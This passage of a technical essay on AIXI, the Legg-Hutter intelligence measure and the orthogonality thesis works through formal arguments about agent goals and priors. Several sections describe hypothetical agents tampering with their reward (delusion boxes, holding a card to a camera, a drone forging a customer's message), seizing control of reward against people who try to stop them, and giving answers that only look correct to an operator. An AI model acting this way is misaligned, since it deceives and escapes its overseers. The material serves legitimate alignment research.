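where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $E$ is the set of computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of that environment, so simpler environments count for more. The score $\Upsilon$ is the agent's *Legg-Hutter intelligence*. Nobody can compute it exactly, though Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical version.

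The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. It scores higher still if it remembers the last two steps instead of one.

The earlier example of the red and blue lights shows why AIXI scores highest. Suppose each red light gives a reward of 0.5 and there are only two environments. Program A, with 3 bits, shows red on the left, and program B, with 5 bits, shows red on the right. An agent that goes left twice scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125. An agent that goes left and then switches sides if it sees blue scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5, or about 0.141. AIXI finds the second plan because it maximizes this sum, which is also its score under $\Upsilon$.

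Legg and Hutter openly call the connection "not coincidental", because they derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Hutter had also started by assuming that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function. AIXI's top score therefore follows from defining intelligence as average success at getting reward and defining AIXI as the agent with the highest average, and is not a discovery about intelligence. The charge of circularity is correct about premise 3.

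The measure also fits the orthogonality thesis less well than one might expect. To score highly, an agent has to pursue reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes this goal as "in a sense" fixed. So agents with high scores would not differ in their final goals, at least in the narrow sense.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, show how strongly the measure favours that one goal. They allow negative rewards, and for every agent $\pi$ they define a dual agent $\bar\pi$, which acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The dual puts all of the original's ingenuity into losing. They then choose a universal machine on which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, where each reward has the opposite sign. To get such a machine, they make every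 program begin with a keyword that states whether its rewards are normal or reversed. On this machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi)$$

An excellent planner whose goal is to minimize reward therefore gets a very negative score. An agent whose choices never depend on the rewards it receives is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. A brilliant paperclip maximizer that ignored the reward signal would get the same score as a machine that repeats one action forever.

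Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score would fit Bostrom's thesis better. They compare the reward-minimizer to a person who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every one right. They decline to say which measure is better. The absolute value would still give the paperclip maximizer a score of 0.

To state the orthogonality thesis fairly, one has to grade each agent by its own goal. It is then almost trivial that every goal has an excellent agent, because for any bounded way of scoring policies, some policy reaches the upper limit of the scores or comes arbitrarily close to it. AIXI adds that the same prior and planning method work for every goal, and only the scoring function changes. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, but only for ideal agents.

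### What a formal counterexample can refute

A defender of the argument can accept all this and stop using the word "intelligent". Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. A single possible agent that does not respect those rights would refute this claim, whatever people call its abilities. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star. Defining intelligence so that this machine has none would not make it less powerful.

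The reply is sound, but it refutes fewer people than it seems to. AIXI's formula has no step for evaluating whether its goal is worth having, and AIXI cannot rewrite the formula. Someone who believes that reflection leads capable minds to a shared morality would therefore not expect AIXI to reach it. Yudkowsky concedes that the simplest formulas leave this possibility open. He points instead to later designs for agents that can rewrite themselves, which still allow a free choice of utility function. These designs are better counterexamples than AIXI because the agents can change themselves but judge each proposed change by their present goals. A paperclip maximizer would normally refuse to become friendly to humanity, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

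### Richer definitions of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for catastrophic risk from AI relies on two different meanings of intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their argument and replies to it. The claim that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control is about general intelligence, which includes every important mental ability that people have. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, and Müller and Cannon quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They say that an AI with general intelligence could reason about ethics, so it could see that its goal was bad and change it.

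Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who believe in AI risk readily suppose that this AI could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström replies that the AI could consider the idea but would reject it as false. To this AI, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone need not be bad in that sense. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He recognizes that a moral realist, who thinks some things are bad whatever anyone's goals are, could object to this reading of "bad". He leaves some issues about moral realism unsettled but still thinks the argument for risk is worth taking seriously.

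The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. This answer is too easy. It treats every apparent change of goal as evidence that the original goal was different, so no machine could ever count against the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky says he wants the thesis to be true in practice and not just by definition.

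AIXI cannot settle this dispute. People who favour a richer definition of intelligence do not accept that it consists in getting reward, so AIXI's score gives them no reason to change their minds. Legg and Hutter expected some researchers to reject their definition for reasons like this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their proposal to measure intelligence by performance in decisions, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The scores also depend on which universal machine is used to define simplicity.

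A better definition of intelligence would not be enough to refute the thesis either, because a very capable planner with no interest in morality would be dangerous under any definition. If good planning requires moral insight that changes the agent's goals, the thesis is false for physical agents, but AIXI gives no evidence for or against this.

### Independent goals without separate parts

The argument is meant to show that an agent's goals are independent of its ability. It treats the two as separate parts of the agent only because that makes the proof easier. In his draft, Armstrong describes a utility function "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". He then drops this assumption, because neural networks, evolved programs and humans are not built that way. For such agents he relies partly on the wide range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial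 killers. The published version also mentions that brilliant scientists have had varied morals, and describes Darwin as humanitarian and Newton as vindictive.

The philosopher Ned Block's objection to behavioural tests of intelligence helps to show the difference between the two claims. He imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. Suppose someone with unlimited resources works out what the best agent for goal G would do after every possible history of up to a million steps, and writes the answers in a table. For a million steps, a machine that follows the table is exactly as effective as that agent. But no part of the table makes forecasts or states the goal, and the designer might have to rewrite entries throughout to change the goal.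 There is such a table for every goal that has a best agent, so among these machines goals are independent of ability even though none of them has separable parts for prediction and goals.

The argument from AIXI could therefore hold even if, as the AI researcher Jessica Taylor objects, the beliefs and goals of finite agents cannot be cleanly separated. It also gives no reason to expect that a real agent has a part that holds its goal. Another of Armstrong's arguments, however, relies on separability. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, and connects it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI uses the oracle to predict the result of each option and picks the best one by the standard of G, so the pair acts as a superintelligent agent with goal G. This works only if someone can build an oracle whose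 answers do not depend on any goals it has.

Neither independence nor separability implies anything about which goals are likely or easy to produce. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's short version of the construction, in which one finds out how many paperclips each action would lead to and connects the answer to a machine's motor output. The paper adds that just because something can be built is no reason to expect that people will build it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, concludes from the thesis that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. That is right if "automatically" means "necessarily", but the thesis doesn't show that such goals are unlikely to emerge, because it assigns no probabilities.

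Even if an intelligent agent can have a particular goal, it may not keep it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its code. It offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the captive adopts the final goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive calculates that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses such cases to argue against the claim that intelligence and goals are compatible in every environment. The cases do not count against the weaker claim that each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment.

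Predicting an agent's goals therefore requires knowing where it came from. Bostrom suggests looking at its designers' aims and competence or, for a digital copy of a human brain, at the original person's motives. Armstrong's draft treats the thesis partly as a statement of ignorance. On this reading, before people start building AIs, a superintelligent AI could have more or less any goal as far as anyone knows. He expected the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first such systems, when people would know enough about the methods to expect particular goals, either those the designers wanted or specific mistakes. Companies now train very capable systems by known methods, so on his account evidence from those methods should count for more than an argument about all possible agents.

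## Which goals can be put into AIXI

Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis requires AIXI to accept any measurable goal, but AIXI's ability to do so depends on how the designer states the goal. The designer can reward the agent for achieving it, give the agent a function that scores its whole history, or define the goal as something in the world itself, such as diamonds. AIXI handles rewards by definition and, with some extra work, most ways of scoring a history. The proposals for making it pursue diamonds are much less complete.

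### One goal with many sources of reward

Suppose a designer wants paperclips and gives AIXI a reward of 1 for each one that crosses a scale at the end of a factory line. AIXI's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. While the scale works properly, AIXI behaves just like an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. But it would drop pebbles on the scale instead if that earned more reward.

The reader who objected to Armstrong's draft had this problem in mind, and wrote that giving AIXI a utility function over a model of the world would take major rewriting. A footnote in the published version of *General purpose intelligence* sets aside the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how a symbol comes to refer to something in the world. This is a major omission, because the argument depends on the reading on the scale referring to paperclips.

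Yudkowsky accepts that the objection is true of this design. He says that AIXItl, the bounded variant, can only care about direct functions of its sensory data, and that reworking it to care about creating massive diamonds would not be easy. He thinks this doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis doesn't require every design to suit every goal. He is right, but a defender of the thesis then needs some other example of an agent whose goal is to make diamonds.

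In 2011, Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, argued that reinforcement learning, which directs an agent through rewards, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People have other goals, so very capable agents of this kind would often come into conflict with them. A reward maximizer tries to predict what rewards a person will give it, so it has a reason to influence that person. Dewey contrasted it with an agent that judges future events by the utility function it already has, and so gains nothing by changing anyone's mind about rewards.

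### The delusion box

Also in 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that alters percepts before they reach the agent. The agent can set the box to show anything. The box is part of the environment and leaves the agent unchanged, so it fits AIXI's assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. Many stories about agents that tamper with themselves conflict with that assumption.

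Suppose honest work at the factory earns an average reward of 0.8 per step. Building a box takes 5 steps without reward, and afterwards the agent receives 1 at every step. Over $m$ steps, work earns $0.8m$ and the box earns $m-5$, so the box is better if the agent looks more than 25 steps ahead. With 100 steps to go, the agent should prefer the box, which earns 95, to work, which earns 80.

The name "delusion box" is slightly misleading, because AIXI can use the box without being deluded about anything. Its programs can predict correctly that the box will deliver ones, and its formula has no term for where the ones come from. Ring and Orseau thought that an agent with a utility function over its observations could also choose to use the box. Of the agents they considered, they thought only one that seeks knowledge would have no reason to use it.

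### The message and what it refers to

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the agent could never distinguish its reward from what the reward is supposed to stand for. They imagine a magic box whose screen shows how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that the reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number in front of the camera.

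The agent can test the hypotheses by holding up a card with a 1 on it to the camera. In this set-up it will receive a reward of 1, because the camera sends the reward. The agent then discards the hypothesis its designers hoped it would adopt.

Suppose the box normally shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test loses it at most 1 unit of reward. If the camera hypothesis has probability $p$, the expected gain from the test is $p \times 0.4 \times 1{,}000 = 400p$. The agent should run the test unless $p$ is below 1/400. The camera hypothesis's program would have to be about nine bits longer than its rival's for AIXI's prior to make $p$ that low.

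The argument assumes that the agent can think of the camera hypothesis and plan sensibly while it is unsure of its goal. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and that it gives up little by running the test. Finally, the agent must have some way to take control of its reward and be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that a system with very restricted actions would have no way to take control, but access to the internet could provide many.

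AIXI meets the assumptions about hypotheses and planning by definition. The assumption about bias is less certain, because a designer could choose a universal machine on which the intended hypothesis is much shorter, though she would first have to know how to write that hypothesis down.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a plain account of the argument by its authors in The Conversation, warns that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Such an agent, it argues, could always use more energy to make its control of the reward a little safer. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, it would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. This step depends much more on facts about the physical world than the argument about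 the camera does.

AIXI pursues reward by definition. People often object that systems trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward, and they may well be right about those systems. The question comes up in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

### Designs that avoid tampering

Cohen and colleagues discuss several alternatives and have concerns about all of them. An agent could imitate people, avoid risks, or infer from people's behavior what they want. It could choose at random among the better actions a person might take (quantilization). Or it could be myopic, looking only a short way ahead.

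Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that nobody can direct AIXI to arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually seize control of its reward. Their alternative, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and an episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI is myopic in that it maximizes reward only for the current episode, so nothing it could arrange outside the room would increase that reward in time.

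BoMAI needs the right beliefs about its reward as well as a short horizon. In one model the reward might depend only on events in the room, and in another it might depend on events outside. Both could fit the data so far, but an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to interfere with the outside world. The designers therefore give less prior weight to models that use more memory, because they assume that a model which includes the outside world needs more. They prove that with a severe enough penalty BoMAI very probably ends up planning with a harmless model. It also eventually collects reward at a human level or better.

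This result makes it hard to treat the prior as the agent's beliefs and the reward as its goal. BoMAI's designers make its aims harmless partly by changing its prior, which determines what the agent believes its reward depends on. BoMAI still seeks reward, so it has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, which needs to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell.

Another approach is to have the agent evaluate every future with its current reward function, including futures in which someone has altered the function, so that altering it brings no benefit. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent could still feed the function false inputs, as the delusion box does. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat that as a separate type of tampering, with its own solutions, in *Reward tampering problems and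 solutions in reinforcement learning*.

Dewey proposed a *value learner*, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats its history as evidence about it. It scores a possible future history $h$ by

$$\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $u$ ranges over the candidate utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the probabilities here are the ones the agent would have if that future came about. The post's example is a drone that can take someone's sandwich to their home or their workplace.

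Suppose the drone believes there is a 0.6 probability that the customer wants the sandwich at work and a 0.4 probability that the customer wants it at home. Flights to work succeed 80% of the time, and flights home always succeed. If the drone asks first, its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. But suppose it can also forge a message from the customer that says "home". If its rule of evidence accepts any message as proof, then after forging the message the drone will be certain that the customer wants the sandwich at home. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from forging the message, and does so. If the rule gives forged messages no weight, forging one doesn't raise the drone's expected utility.

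So the value learner is only as good as the rule $P(u\mid h)$, which the designer has to supply. In *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter let the agent use its reward signal as evidence about $u$. They try to prevent tricks like the drone's with a restriction on the agent's actions that is defined in terms of its beliefs.

### Scoring whole histories

The value learner's formula gives each history a single number, so it is a utility function over histories. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI has an optimal policy for every *continuous* utility function, and they give an example of what can go wrong when the function is not continuous.

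In the example, an agent can take a certain action at any step, and only the first time counts. Acting at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, and never acting is worth nothing. The value is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. Whatever step the agent picks, the next one is better, so there is no best policy. An agent that always postponed the action to get a slightly higher value would wait forever and get 0. Alex Mennen had used almost the same example in a 2012 LessWrong post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*.

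A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. A history in which the agent acts at step 1,000 agrees for 999 steps with one in which it never acts, but their utilities are 0.999 and 0. The difference grows if the agent acts later, so this utility function is not continuous. Discounting would make it continuous. If the utility of acting shrinks by 10% per step, acting at step $t$ is worth $0.9^t(1-1/t)$, which peaks at about 0.49 at step 4 and then falls toward 0, the utility of never acting.

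The condition allows many goals, including every goal that depends only on the first million steps, however strange. But it excludes some familiar ones, such as a utility function that gives 1 to a history without lies and 0 to a history with even one. This function is not continuous, because two histories could agree for a billion steps, then differ by a single lie and have utilities of 1 and 0. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but it is not always necessary, since the best policy here is never to lie. A designer could make the function continuous by counting later lies for less, though someone who believes in absolute prohibitions might call that a different goal.

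Continuity also puts an upper limit on utility, because only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step. An agent that values every red light at 1, with no discount and no limit on the total, therefore fails the continuity condition.

Mennen suggests a compromise for utility functions with no best policy. At the start, the agent picks any policy whose expected utility is within a tiny amount of the upper limit, then sticks to it. In the waiting example, it could commit to acting at step 1,000 and lose only 0.001.

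### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then print nothing more. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the agent has to include them. The probabilities that a hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the next percept may then add up to less than 1, which leaves a gap of

$$1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

after history $h$ and action $a$. The usual sum of rewards handles the gap automatically, because percepts that never arrive add nothing to it. A utility function over whole histories has no such default, so the designer must decide what the gap means.

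She could read it as the probability that the history ends there, meaning that the agent dies. She then has to say how good each unfinished history is. Or she could read it as ignorance, meaning that the program has only failed to predict what comes next. The agent must then consider every possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule for this case that assumes the worst continuation.

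Their example of a dangerous environment shows how much the choice can matter. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If a stop means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should take action 1.

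If a stop means that the agent doesn't know what comes next, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

| How the agent treats the gap | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
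| Death, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −1/3 |

The first two rows have the same programs, weights and rewards, but different best actions. How we interpret a belief has therefore affected what the agent values. The two readings agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then has the same value as death.

In the last row, subtracting 3 from every reward makes death attractive under the death reading, because a dead agent receives 0 and a living one receives negative rewards. The same subtraction would make no difference to an agent that could not die, since every policy would lose the same amount. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents of this kind.

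They know of no strong argument that the gap usually corresponds to a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The agent could instead ignore programs that have stopped and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A designer who plugs in a utility function has to choose how to treat the gap. Like the choice of horizon, this choice is not clearly part of either the agent's beliefs or its goal.

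### Goals about the world

*Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post by Anja, compares AIXI to someone who tries to raise the bars on a screen but cannot connect them to anything in the environment. Anja proposed replacing the rewards with a utility function over histories. Mennen replied that such a function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. The designer could penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the designer's instructions.

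A commenter on *The problem with AIXI*, another LessWrong post, argues that a utility function over sense data is either wrong or has a second induction system hidden inside it. To score a camera's pictures by how many diamonds exist, the function would have to infer from the pictures where the diamonds are, which is the kind of inference AIXI's programs already make. The agent's goal would then contain a second world model, so improving the agent's predictions would not by itself improve its judgement about diamonds.

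The utility function is hard to apply to the programs, although this seems more natural because they are already models of the world. Solomonoff's method selects programs only for printing the right percepts, so they share no common description of objects. One program may track atoms, another may calculate with fields that fill all of space, and a third may contain nothing that anyone would recognize as an object. A designer might define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, but the programs have no common structure that this definition could refer to.

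Mennen's proposal is to let the utility function score every program directly. If $u(q,a_{1:m})$ is the value of everything that happens when program $q$ runs with actions $a_{1:m}$, the agent chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In AIXI's formula, the rewards stand outside the last sum, which is over programs, because a given future contains the same rewards whichever program produced it. If the value of a future depends on the program, it has to go inside that sum.

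This lets the agent care about things it cannot see. Suppose that in one possible future it sees ten diamonds. A 4-bit program produces this observation with real diamonds, and a 6-bit program produces it with a film projector. Their weights rescale to 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent expects eight diamonds. Building a projector would not help it, because it does not value filmed diamonds.

Mennen concludes that the agent would not hack its own input. That is correct if the function $u$ is right, but $u$ now has to identify the diamonds in every possible program. Prediction gives only limited help with this. If the two programs print the same percepts whatever the agent does, no experiment can change their relative weights. Their lengths could be swapped on another universal machine, and the agent would then expect two diamonds however much it learned.

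Goals with no upper limit on utility raise another problem, because their expected utility may not converge. A 100-bit program has a weight of $2^{-100}$, but it could describe a world with $2^{1000}$ diamonds. It would then add $2^{900}$ to the expected number of diamonds, and longer programs could add even more. Mennen avoids this by assuming an upper limit on utility. De Blanc had earlier examined when such sums converge for utility functions over percepts, in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009).

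*The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares, describes what could happen if the function fails to find its object. Programmers use an atomic model of physics to teach a system to value diamond, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the model. Later the system develops a better model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may find no carbon atoms there, so every outcome in the new model gets the same score. Even if the new model has a probability of 0.999999, it gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. So although the agent would predict the world extremely well, it would base its plans entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that atoms are fundamental.

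### Finding the goal again in a new model

Bill Hibbard's proposal draws on human motivation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he observes that watching a film updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. He suggests that an agent could avoid deluding itself if its utility function also referred to the model it infers from its observations.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) works through a small example in which the environment is partly random, but observations help the agent predict it. The agent can also set its own observations directly, which serves as a delusion box. Its designer cannot name the part of the model she cares about because the agent has not learned the model yet. Instead, she writes a specification, and the agent looks for something in the learned model that matches it. If the agent faked its observations, it would lose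 useful information without changing the part of the world that matches the specification.

This is a good answer to the delusion box, provided the agent finds the right match. The example has only a few true-or-false variables, but in a model of the whole world, a specification of diamonds might also match glass, pictures of diamonds or something nobody had thought of. Since the model depends on the whole history, new evidence can also change what the goal refers to.

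In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal no longer makes sense. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. He notes that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, which stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for what they care about.

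His solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. If $\phi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s'$, the new utility function is

$$u_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,u_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, a program also searches for a reverse translation. A good pair of translations lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match.

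De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as desired.

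De Blanc is generous in saying that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information, since the middle of the five locations comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. The test was also easy. The agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so a utility function over percepts would have worked without any translation.

A harder goal to translate would be standing at the third of the old model's four locations. With de Blanc's figures, the translated utility is 1 at the fourth of the new model's five locations and about 0.5 at the middle one, so the agent would go to the fourth. This is right if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if she meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions fit the same location in the old model, so no method using only the two models could determine which she meant.

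De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also covers only finite-state models, while AIXI would need a translation for every program in its mixture. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values, since they go through similar crises. People who learn that matter is mostly empty space generally still want diamonds and can ask a jeweller for them. So at least some physical agents can have goals about the world, but the evidence for this comes from people, not from AIXI.

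## Whether AIXI's predictive half is free of goals

Solomonoff's formula contains programs, their lengths and their outputs, none of which is a goal. Goals may still influence AIXI's predictions in three ways. Someone has to choose the universal machine, and that choice can decide what AIXI does. AIXI also gathers its own evidence, so its goal affects what it observes. And some of the programs in its prior may describe whole worlds, with inhabitants who have aims of their own.

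### A passive predictor on a different machine

One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a description of the other machine. Suppose the description takes 300 bits. Any program for the old machine then runs on the new one with 300 bits added at the front, so for every string $x$

$$K_{\text{new}}(x)\le K_{\text{old}}(x)+300$$

This is the *invariance theorem*. If the old machine guaranteed at most 100 mistakes on a sequence, the new one guarantees at most 400, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

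Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a related guarantee that holds for every sequence, including those that no program could produce. He treats the mixture as a pool of forecasters. A forecaster loses 1 bit when it gives a probability of one half to what happens, 2 bits when it gives a quarter, and so on. If forecaster $i$ starts with weight $w(i)$, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that forecaster's by more than $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits. A forecaster with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore get at most 10 bits ahead. A different machine would change the weights and therefore the maximum lead, but the lead would still be limited.

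The guarantee holds only because Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, which Sterkenburg explains with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can make a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

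*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a conflict between two common defences of the method. The first is that the choice of machine matters little, because predictions based on different machines converge as data comes in. The second is that the ideal's uncomputability matters little, because computable approximations exist. But the approximations do not always converge, so a real predictor cannot rely on the first defence.

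Any real predictor will therefore miss some patterns, and its designer would sensibly choose which ones based on what the predictions are for. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) says that a universal agent should be biased towards our world. This kind of bias is an assumption about facts, and designers with very different goals could all use it.

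### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

The invariance theorem protects a passive predictor from a bad choice of universal machine, but it does not protect AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing universal machines that make AIXI behave very badly.

The first construction is a machine for an agent that lives for $m$ steps. Every program on this machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the agent's action is passed on unchanged or swapped for the other action. In the earlier example with the lights, program A, with weight 0.8, showed red on the left, and program B, with weight 0.2, showed red on the right. With the extra bits, the probability of red is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × ½ = 0.5 on the left, and also 0.5 on the right. Seeing a red light doesn't help the agent, because a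 new bit governs the next step. Every policy has the same expected reward over the agent's lifetime, so Leike and Hutter call this the *indifference prior*.

The machine is admittedly unnatural. All its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, the extra bits run out and the agent can start to learn. A passive predictor would also have trouble on such a machine, since its error bound would allow more than $m$ mistakes.

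The second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, is more worrying because a longer life doesn't help. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves just as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

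where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the two weights rescale to about 0.952 and 0.048. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying $\pi$ has an expected value of at most 0.048 per step, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.05 from obedience. And while it obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical forecasts, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights.

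Suppose the task is to guess the next bit of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior would follow $\pi$ and earn 1/3 per step, while an agent that guessed at random would earn 1/2. This problem disappears if AIXI looks only one step ahead, because the threat mostly concerns later rewards.

The dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with about 5 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. This would raise a passive predictor's error bound by about 5, but the same small change can determine everything AIXI ever does.

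A designer could use the dogmatic prior to make AIXI behave as if it had a particular goal, by building that goal into its beliefs. If $\pi$ is the policy of a competent paperclip maker, AIXI will make paperclips for as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, although paperclips appear in neither its reward nor its formula.

There are still ways to distinguish this agent from one that wants to make paperclips. Suppose someone forces it to disobey $\pi$ once and it then receives an ordinary reward. That rules out $\nu$, and from then on the agent plans with the ordinary mixture. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would go back to making them.

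Another test is to change the goal and keep the prior fixed. Suppose two agents have different explicit utility functions but the same prior, under which leaving a lit room very probably leads to permanent darkness. The agent that values light will stay, while the one that values darkness will leave at once. The prior is the same for both, so it doesn't contain a goal, but it affects what each agent learns. If the lights are in fact on outside, only the agent that values darkness will find out.

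### Every policy is optimal by some standard

These constructions also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Legg-Hutter intelligence weights environments by their simplicity on some machine, and AIXI gets the top score only if it uses the same machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine.

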